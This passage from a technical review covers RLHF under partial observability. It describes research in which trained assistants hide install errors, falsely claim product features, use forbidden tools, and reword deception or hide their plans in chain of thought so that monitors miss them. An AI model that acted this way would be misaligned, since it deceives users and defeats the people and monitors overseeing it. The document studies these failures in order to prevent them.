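This calculation uses comparisons that involve installing NumPy without Python, which no sensible assistant would do. If they are left out, the remaining comparisons don't determine the reward of the failed state relative to that of the end state, and the ambiguity returns.

How long an observation lasts can provide similar information. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, two hidden states look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose a blank screen means that the assistant is either checking its work throughout or idle throughout. The user thinks there is a 20% chance that it was checking after a one-step blank, and a 50% chance after a two-step blank. If the user values the short blank at 2 in total and the long one at 10, the only rewards that fit are 10 for each step of checking and 0 for each step of idling. If the user had given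 the same probabilities after both blanks, many pairs of rewards would fit.

### Why the naive answer can survive

Knowing the evaluator's belief doesn't by itself rule out G_obs, the return function that naive RLHF infers. G_obs assigns every trajectory that produces a given log the same return, which is the evaluator's expected return for that log. If the evaluator considers only trajectories that fit the log, averaging G_obs over their belief gives the same value, so G_obs is consistent with every comparison. The learner can reject G_obs only if no reward function could produce it.

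In Example B, no rewards can produce these returns, which is also why the naive learner fitted the data imperfectly in the simulations. In the backup example, each outcome has its own state, so rewards can produce any returns. The same holds for a language model that receives one score for a complete response, as in direct preference optimization. In these cases, the learner needs some other restriction on what the evaluator might value.

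The naive answer isn't ruled out in Example A either. Lang and colleagues prove that the example's ambiguity isn't zero by considering two kinds of successful CUDA installation that look the same in the log. If the user thinks the two are equally likely, adding any amount to the reward for one and subtracting it from the other doesn't change the user's comparisons. With p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 and r = 1, hiding errors looks like the best policy once the shift towards success with errors suppressed exceeds 0.5.

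The algebra allows a second shift, which the proof doesn't need. After the drivers are installed, stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, but they look the same to the evaluator. At p_H = 0.5, their average is −2. The learner can raise the return of a hidden failure and lower that of stopping by the same amount, provided it makes the same change for the completely empty log. A shift of 3 makes both worth −2, which is the naive answer. The comparisons therefore can't determine how much the user minds a hidden failure.

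The policy that training selects depends on how far the learned returns lie along this path from the true returns to the naive ones. If the learner gives both kinds of success their correct return of 11, then with p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, training selects hiding errors once the learned returns are more than a third of the way along. With p = 0.1 and p_H = 0.9, training still selects stopping, the best policy, for about the first 65% of the way.

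The second shift exists because Lang and colleagues give the user the same suspicion of both silent logs. If the two suspicions differ, comparing the logs reveals how bad a hidden failure is, but the evidence is weak if they differ only slightly. Suppose a hidden failure is 6 worse than stopping and the suspicions are 0.51 and 0.50. The effect on the comparisons is then only 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. A learner who thought that the suspicions differed by 0.02 would conclude that a hidden failure is only 3 worse than stopping.

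### Simulations with a known belief

Lang and colleagues built this knowledge into the training procedure they had used for the naive runs. The learner still proposes a reward for each state. Γ turns the rewards into returns, B turns the returns into an expected return for each log, and the choice formula turns the expected returns into predicted choices. The learner then adjusts the rewards to make the predictions match the synthetic evaluator's choices. The procedure needs β as well as B. With unlimited data, the learner fits the choices perfectly if and only if its return function is one that Theorem 5.2 allows.

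They compared the two learners in the same four settings, with r = 1.

| Setting | Naive RLHF selects | With the belief known | Best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | No |
| A: p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | Try CUDA with normal logging | Stop after the drivers | Yes |
| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install NumPy quietly | Yes |
| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | Install NumPy verbosely | Install NumPy quietly | Yes |

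The theory guarantees the two successes in Example B but guarantees nothing in Example A, because both settings there leave the same kinds of ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to this ambiguity and the success in the second to luck. The thresholds of a third and 65% suggest that the second setting could tolerate more error, but nothing kept the fitting procedure within that margin. All ten runs in each setting selected the same policy, so the luck was in where the procedure tends to settle rather than in random variation between runs.

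Knowing the user's belief doesn't correct it, so in the last setting the quiet installation still looks worse to the user than the verbose one. A user who judged the two trained assistants by their logs would conclude that the better method had produced the worse assistant.

The learner in these runs received the same belief matrix that was used to generate the choices. The results show what a correct model of the evaluator can achieve, but not whether anyone could obtain such a model for a person.

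### When the correction makes things worse

A learner that knows the evaluator's belief can do worse than naive RLHF, as Lang and colleagues show in Example C.29. Suppose an assistant has three options. Options *a* and *b* look the same to the evaluator and are worth 1 each, while *c* looks different and is worth 2. Naive RLHF correctly selects *c*, because the evaluator values both *a* and *b* at 1 whatever they believe about them.

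If the learner is given the evaluator's belief that *a* and *b* are equally likely, the feedback shows only that their average return is 1. Returns of 6 for *a* and −4 for *b* fit this average. A learner that uses these values selects *a* and loses 1. The loss can be of any size, because if *a* and *b* were both worth −100, returns of 10 and −210 would fit just as well.

The naive learner succeeds here because it assumes that things that look alike are equally good, and in this case they are. The better-informed learner drops that assumption without replacing it. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among the return functions that fit the feedback, and suggest looking for ways to act conservatively under this uncertainty.

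One cautious rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. In Example C.29, this gives the right answer, since *c* is worth 2 under every return function that fits, while *a* and *b* could be arbitrarily bad. In the backup example, the rule chooses badly. A usable backup could be worth any amount under the returns that fit, so the thorough method has no guaranteed value and the rule selects the partial backup, which gives the user 5 instead of 9. To select the thorough method, the learner would also have to know, for example, that a corrupt backup is never worth more than a usable one. The thorough method would then be worth at least 6.3 and the fast one at most 7 but possibly far less, so the rule would correctly select the thorough method.

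### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

Theorem 5.4 covers a learner whose belief matrix contains errors, in a task where the true matrix leaves no ambiguity. The learner selects the return function whose expected returns, calculated with the wrong matrix, come closest to the evaluator's actual ones. If the error in the matrix has size at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖Ĝ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q.

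For a list of returns, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because Q depends on the true belief matrix and on Γ but not on ρ, halving the error in the assumed belief halves the bound. No policy's value can be wrong by more than ‖Ĝ − G‖, so the regret is at most twice that.

In the proof, the learner's estimate takes the form used for linear regression, which involves the inverse of a matrix built from B. A known result limits how much an inverse can change when its matrix changes slightly.

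Q is large when some change to the returns barely shows in the evaluator's choices. Let m be the smallest factor by which B scales any return function that rewards can produce, and M the largest. An ambiguity would make m zero. Lang and colleagues' formula for Q is then

Q = (M / m²) × (12M² / m² + 1).

With M = 1, Q is 13 at m = 1, 196 at m = 0.5 and about 120,000 at m = 0.1. A small m also limits the theorem to smaller errors. At m = 0.1, ρ must be below about 0.0025, and at that limit the bound is 300 times the size of the returns, which is too loose to help the learner. The bound also grows with ‖G‖, so it gets looser as the number of trajectories rises. Even adding a constant to every return can loosen it, though this doesn't change what the evaluator wants.

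The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, but Example B shows that weak evidence is still a problem. The learner infers the reward for a quiet success by dividing the apparent worth of the silent log, 5p_D, by the value it assumes for p_D. With the optimistic user, assuming 0.92 instead of 0.9 gives 4.89 instead of 5. With the doubtful user, assuming 0.12 instead of 0.1 gives 4.17. At p = 0.5 and r = 1, training returns to verbose logging, and so to overjustification, once the inferred reward falls below 4. With the doubtful user, this happens when the assumed p_D exceeds 0.125, which is only 0.025 above the true value.

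The theorem also assumes that the choice formula and β are correct, and it gives no guarantee for tasks like Example A, where an ambiguity remains even with the true belief matrix.

### Where a belief model could come from

A learner can't infer the evaluator's belief from the comparisons alone. In Example B, a silent log that looks worth 4.5 fits both a user who assigns probability 0.9 to a success worth 5 and one who assigns 0.5 to a success worth 9. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner can't infer both a person's values and how they choose without further assumptions. The learner therefore needs another source of information about the belief, such as asking evaluators how likely they think it is that NumPy is installed.

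The whole matrix is too large to write down for realistic tasks. With ten states and twenty steps, there are up to 10²⁰ state sequences, and each evaluator would need a separate matrix. Lang and colleagues suggest learning a model that generates the beliefs, or modelling what people expect about the features of the outcome they care about.

Lang and Forré develop the second suggestion with the feature-based evaluator described earlier. The learner uses the features the evaluator believed were present to infer how much weight the evaluator gives each one, then applies those weights to the features that were actually present. The short list of features supplies the restriction that was missing from the rewards. Suppose the only feature in the backup example is whether the backup is usable. "Backup finished" looks 7 better to the user than "backup failed", and the user believes to degree 0.7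 that the backup is usable, so the feature's weight is 10. Applying that weight to what actually happened gives 10 for a usable backup and 0 for a corrupt one.

However, the list of features must be right. If it also contains "the files are corrupt" as a separate feature with its own weight, the learner again has one equation with two unknowns. If it leaves out something the user cares about, the learner may attribute the effect to the wrong feature. Instead of an exact model, Lang and Forré require only that the learner's model *cover* the evaluator's, which means roughly that it can express whatever the evaluator believes and values. They propose building such models from foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI systems. A longer list is more likely to cover the evaluator's model but leaves more room for ambiguity.

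### Beliefs about what the system can do

Evaluators also have beliefs about what a system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly but worse for one that might go over the edge. An evaluator who sees only the start of each drive has to judge the drives by what they think the car can do.

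In this model, the evaluator imagines a policy that the system will follow and judges each action by its *advantage*, the amount by which it beats what that policy would achieve on average from the same state. An existing model has the evaluator imagine perfect behaviour. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, depending on how the system plays afterwards. An evaluator who imagines perfect play values the risky action at 1 and prefers it. If the trained system wins only 40% of the time, following this preference yields −0.2 on average. An evaluator who prefers the safe action because they underrate a system that would win 80% of the time forgoes 0.6 on average.

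Dandekar and colleagues define an evaluator's ideal belief about the system as one that leads to the best policy training can produce from a given set of comparisons. In their synthetic experiments, believing that the system would behave optimally was often not ideal. For a setting with a finite table of states and comparisons between single steps, they also bound the loss in the trained policy's return by how far the evaluator's belief departs from the ideal. Theorem 5.4 covers a different error, in which the learner is wrong about the evaluator.

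In their human study, priming participants with information about a system's capabilities had a statistically significant effect on the participants' preferences. A belief model estimated under one set of instructions may therefore fail under another. But a developer may also be able to use instructions to influence evaluators' beliefs instead of having to infer them. The study concerned beliefs about capability, so it doesn't show that instructions would have a similar effect on a user's suspicion of a silent log.

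### When the learner can't see the state either

So far the learner has known exactly what happened in every trajectory, and only the evaluator has had incomplete information. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, drop the assumption that the learner has full information. For example, an assistant sees a user's messages and clicks, but not the user's goals or how they interpreted an answer. The learner must infer these hidden states from its observations, using a model of how states change that it has also learned from data.

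A wrong model of the dynamics leads to wrong beliefs about the hidden states, which distort the description of each trajectory and therefore the rewards fitted to the comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the final error by a sum of three terms. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and vanishes as that number grows. The second comes from the wrong model, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third is a bias from the regularisation that keeps the fit stable.

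The second part could grow without limit over a long episode, since every step adds a new error to the belief. They prove that it doesn't if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the system takes the same action in different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. When κ_P is high, the environment's state soon depends little on where it started, so old mistakes about the state stop mattering. The errors from single steps then add up to at most 1/(1 − α) times the bound for one step. That factor is 2 if κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, and about 14 if κ_P = 0.7 and κ_Φ = 0.3.

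The installation tasks are far from meeting this condition. Installing the drivers from the starting state always leads to "drivers installed", while the same command in the end state leads to no other state, so the next states don't overlap and κ_P is zero. The log lines also differ, so κ_Φ is zero too, which gives α = 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner might still keep track of the state in such a task. Software tasks tend to have this lack of overlap, because a deleted file or a failed installation usually stays that way until someone repairs it.

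## Showing the evaluator more and penalising deception

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs does not make the evaluator better informed. Developers can instead change the feedback. Theorem 4.5 assumes that the evaluator misjudges some outcomes and that training maximises apparent value alone, so a remedy can either improve the evaluator's judgements or add another term to the training objective.

### Waiting for the outcome

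A user who reads "backup finished" has to guess whether the files are usable. If they try to restore the files before giving feedback, they will rate a usable backup 10 and a corrupt one 0. The fast method then scores 4 and the thorough one 9, their true values, so delaying feedback until after this test removes the evaluation error itself.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to chatbots that give advice. How good advice is depends on what happens when the user follows it, so someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends is rating a prediction, which the chatbot's own words can make too optimistic. Waiting for real consequences is slow and could harm people, so a language model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

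In the main experiment, a user shops for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot sees the full details of three products, but the user has to ask about them. Buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. The utility of a suitable purchase is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model on a separately fitted reward function.

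| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two products had the required 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. This set-up fits the theorem better than Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, because the chatbot always has the information it needs to answer correctly.

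Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Users who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

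The first ratings differ by much less than their sampling error, so the study can't establish that people thought the worse chatbot was better, which deceptive inflation requires. But the ratings show a large change in evaluation error, since people gave both chatbots about the same first rating although one was worth 0.59 less to them.

### What a simulated outcome can reveal

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by describing the product more favourably. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own PPO training, true utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator.

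However, this removes only the influence of the chatbot's words. Suppose a simulator uses only the backup log and predicts that 70% of finished backups will restore correctly. Usable and corrupt backups then both look worth 7 on average, as they did to the original user, and the fast method again has the highest apparent value. To correct the user's mistake, the simulator needs facts the user lacks, such as the actual state of the files. Random simulated outcomes also make the observations random, so naive RLHF may no longer maximise apparent value.

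Liang and colleagues prove a bound for consequences that arrive late. If the evaluator sees N steps beyond the conversation, the missing later steps can change the difference between two returns by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound doesn't help with consequences that never become visible. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would never find out if a chatbot had wrongly told them no product was suitable. If users credit such a chatbot with saving them from a bad purchase, it could gain by discouraging any purchase that might visibly disappoint them. The assistant in Example B gains in the same way when it skips NumPy.

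### Checking part of the work in full

Showing the evaluator every outcome may take too many resources, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing judgements based on full observation with judgements based on partial observation. They don't calculate how many judgements of the first kind are needed, but the quantities from the theorem's proof are enough to calculate the number for a simple case.

Suppose evaluators give numerical scores, and the learner averages them. An auditor inspects a random fraction f of the results in full and gives each its true return. The assistant can't predict which results the auditor will inspect. A policy's average score is then (1 − f) × J_obs + f × J. The best policy overtakes the one that looks best to the ordinary evaluator when

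f > (gain in apparent value) / (gain in apparent value + regret).

| Setting | Gain in J_obs | Regret | Full checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast instead of thorough backups | 0.7 | 5 | more than 12% |
| A: p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 | more than 35% |
| A: p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | more than 67% |
| B: p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.5 | more than 78% |

A few checks are enough when the selected policy looks only slightly better but is much worse. Checks work against both overjustification and deceptive inflation, because the auditor neither overestimates nor underestimates anything. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. If the auditor's comparisons aren't labelled as such, the learner faces the same problem as with the unreliable log. If they are labelled, the learner can give them more weight and may need fewer of them.

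Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how to divide a budget between cheap and expensive labels in a simpler setting, where a model learns to classify answers as right or wrong. The expensive labels were correct. The cheap labels came from a small language model and were sometimes wrong, and the researchers assumed they cost a tenth as much. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives averages over three tasks, with the budget expressed as the number of correct labels it could buy.

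| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of 257, the best mix was about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money roughly in half. Spending the second half on the examples where the model's predictions were least certain raised accuracy to 79%, but that gain is close to the variation between runs. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a different set of questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but did not do so reliably for the 8B model.

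These proportions may not hold for RLHF. The small model's errors stayed the same whatever the classifier learned, but a policy trained on partly informed judgements moves towards the outcomes those judgements overrate. An auditor who checked only early behaviour could miss a way of misleading evaluators that appeared later, so the full checks would need to continue throughout training.

### A monitor that looks for deception

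Li and colleagues leave the evaluator's score alone and subtract a penalty from it. Their method is a game between an agent, which does the task, and a monitor, which reads the agent's whole trajectory. The monitor writes a critique that either accuses the agent of a particular deception or reports that there was none. A fixed verifier then scores the critique. A perfect verifier would give

- +c for correctly exposing deception
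- 0 for correctly reporting that there was none
- −c for anything else, such as a false accusation or a missed deception.

The agent receives the evaluator's score minus λ times the monitor's score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The evaluator still sees only part of the trajectory, but training no longer maximises apparent value alone, so Theorem 4.5 doesn't apply.

In an equilibrium of this game, the monitor gives the best possible critique of every trajectory, including those the agent avoids, and the agent's policy is the best response to that monitor. Li and colleagues prove that every finite version of the game has an equilibrium. Their main theorem assumes a perfect verifier and a truly optimal policy π* that involves no deception. In every equilibrium, the monitor is accurate and the agent doesn't deceive if, for every policy π that sometimes deceives,

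λ × (the monitor's expected score for exposing π) > Δ(π) − Δ(π*).

The left side is the expected penalty. The right side is what π gains from evaluation error, compared with the best policy. To prove the theorem, they consider an agent that switches from π* to π. Its payoff changes by

[J(π) − J(π*)] + [Δ(π) − Δ(π*)] − expected penalty.

The first bracket can't be positive, because π* is truly optimal. The penalty exceeds the second bracket by assumption. Deceiving therefore lowers the agent's payoff.

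In Example A with p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 and r = 1, the user overrates the policy of hiding errors by 1.5 and judges normal logging correctly. Half of the attempts end in a hidden failure, so the expected penalty is 0.5λc, and the condition requires λc to exceed 3. Training already favours normal logging once λc exceeds 2, because the apparent value of hiding errors is only 1 higher.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

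A language model used as a verifier will sometimes misjudge critiques. Let ε be the largest amount by which its expected score for any critique can differ from the perfect score. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor stays accurate if ε is less than c/2.

This limit comes from the cases in which the agent has been honest. A correct report of no deception should then score 0 and a false accusation −c. If each score can be off by up to ε in either direction, the gap between them can shrink from c to c − 2ε, which is positive only if ε is below c/2. For example, if c is 1 and ε is 0.6, the correct report could score −0.6 and the false accusation −0.4, so the monitor would learn to accuse honest agents. When the agent has deceived, the gap is 2c, so the monitor can tolerate twice as much error. For the agent to stay honest, the penalty must also exceed the gain from evaluation error after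 allowing for ε.

To reduce these errors, the monitor has to identify the deceptive behaviour, quote evidence for it and explain the connection. The software checks that the quoted text appears in the record, and the verifier then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. The estimated ratio ε/c was 0.18 with Qwen3-8B as the verifier and 0.49 with Gemma3-4B, just inside the limit. Without the quotation check, the ratio rose to 1.01, and the trained agent used a forbidden tool almost every time.

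These estimates don't establish that the theorem's condition holds. Each is twice the larger of the verifier's two average error rates, but the theorem's ε is the worst error on any single input. A verifier with a low average error can still misjudge one type of trajectory every time, and training gives the agent an incentive to find trajectories of that type.

### Results on three tasks

Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the role-playing task, an agent with a hidden motive or an undisclosed mistake answers a user's questions about what it did. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions and can access a forbidden source of correct answers. In WebShop, it buys products and can use two forbidden shortcuts. The researchers first trained each agent for task reward alone, which produced a deceptive model, then continued training with the monitor. Success in the table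 counts only tasks completed without forbidden tools.

| Model | Role-playing: deceptive answers | SearchQA: success | WebShop: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 93.4% → 6.3% | 0.0% → 38.2% | 0.0% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.7% → 9.4% | 0.0% → 46.8% | 1.6% → 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9% → 7.2% | 0.0% → 47.4% | 0.0% → 85.9% |

A smaller monitor with 3 billion parameters worked about as well for Qwen3-8B. Training the monitor mattered much more in some tasks than in others. With an untrained monitor, Qwen3-8B still succeeded in 80.5% of WebShop tasks but gave deceptive answers 96.6% of the time in role-playing. Under another fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply as the agent found wordings the monitor didn't catch.

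The role-playing score, which comes from a learned reward function, fell for all three models (from 1.80 to −0.15 for Gemma3-4B). Li and colleagues point out that deception can raise this score, so its fall may reflect honest admissions and is weak evidence about true value. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched those of human judges on 93.3% of a sample of 480. The other two tasks have explicit rules about forbidden tools, so they don't test whether a monitor can recognise deception where the rules are unclear.

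The fast backup method would be a difficult case because it exhibits deceptive inflation without writing anything false or hiding an error. A verifier that looks for a deceptive act in the trajectory might find none and so not penalise the agent. Training would then still select the fast method.

### What a penalty on deception leaves in place

Overjustification involves no deception, so a perfect monitor would detect nothing. Li and colleagues don't discuss this case, but we can work it out for Example A with p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 and r = 1, where stopping after the drivers is best. We assume a perfect verifier that counts every hidden failure as deception, and set λc = 7.

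| After installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Average score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| CUDA with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −2.86 | −9.16 |

Training selects normal logging with or without the penalty. The assistant reports each failure openly, so the monitor finds no deception to penalise. Raising λ only lowers the score for suppressing errors, an option training rejects even without the penalty. The user still loses 3.5. The full checks described above would fix this case if they covered more than 35% of the results.

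The penalty does help a less suspicious user. Once it rules out hiding errors, which otherwise always looks better than stopping, stopping only has to look better than normal logging:

1 − 6p_H > −2.5, or p_H < 0.58.

A user with p_H = 0.1 would get the best policy with any λc above about 1.2. Telling users about the monitor might therefore prevent both failures, if it made them less suspicious of silent logs. The game doesn't include this step, because it keeps how the evaluator scores fixed.

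None of this contradicts Li and colleagues' theorem, whose conclusion is only that the agent doesn't deceive. But their condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it covers every deceptive policy, including those that choose at random. For example, an assistant that uses normal logging 99% of the time and suppresses errors otherwise gains about 5.4 from evaluation error compared with stopping, almost entirely because the suspicious user underrates stopping. Its expected penalty is only 0.009λc, so λc would have to exceed 600. λc must be even larger if the deception is rarer, and no finite λ is enough for every such policy.

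The condition can hold for all of them only if no honest policy gains more from evaluation error than the best policy does. In that case, an honest but inferior policy can't look better than the best one, so there is no incentive for overjustification even without the penalty.

### Graders that don't read the model's reasoning

The theorem suggests letting evaluators see as much as possible. Yet developers may keep graders from scoring a reasoning model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working on a task. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* explains that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that the chain of thought remains useful for separate monitoring. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some of its training, which affected released models. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence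 that monitoring had become less effective. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Training can change a model's reasoning without changing its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most misbehaviour but makes models hide their intent.

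In Example A with p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, hiding errors looks worth 4.5 to the evaluator and normal logging 3.5. Suppose a grader also reads the chain of thought and deducts 3 whenever it mentions a plan to suppress errors. Hiding errors after writing down the plan now scores 1.5, but hiding them without mentioning the plan still scores 4.5. If the model can do that, training selects it. The user gets the same harmful policy, and a monitor that reads the reasoning no longer finds the plan.

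The case for showing graders more of what happened still holds. If a grader tests whether the backup opens, the assistant has to produce a usable backup or interfere with the test. It can change its written reasoning without doing either. A grader who treats clean reasoning as a sign of honest work also holds the kind of fixed belief the theorem assumes, and training can exploit that belief. A similar problem arose with Li and colleagues' fixed monitor when the agent learned to reword its deception.

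If graders don't see the chain of thought, however, the reward still favours hiding errors, so the theorem applies to the grader just as before. A separate monitor helps only if someone acts on its findings, for example by changing the log so that it records suppressed errors. But developers who simply discarded every model the monitor flagged would be selecting for models it doesn't flag, though less strongly than if they used its findings as a reward.

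OpenAI treats this monitoring as one of several defences, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* calls the models' limited control over their reasoning reassuring. In the example, a model with little control would find it harder to hide errors without mentioning its plan. Developers can still give graders the command records, files and test results, and reserve the chain of thought for monitors whose findings don't affect the reward.
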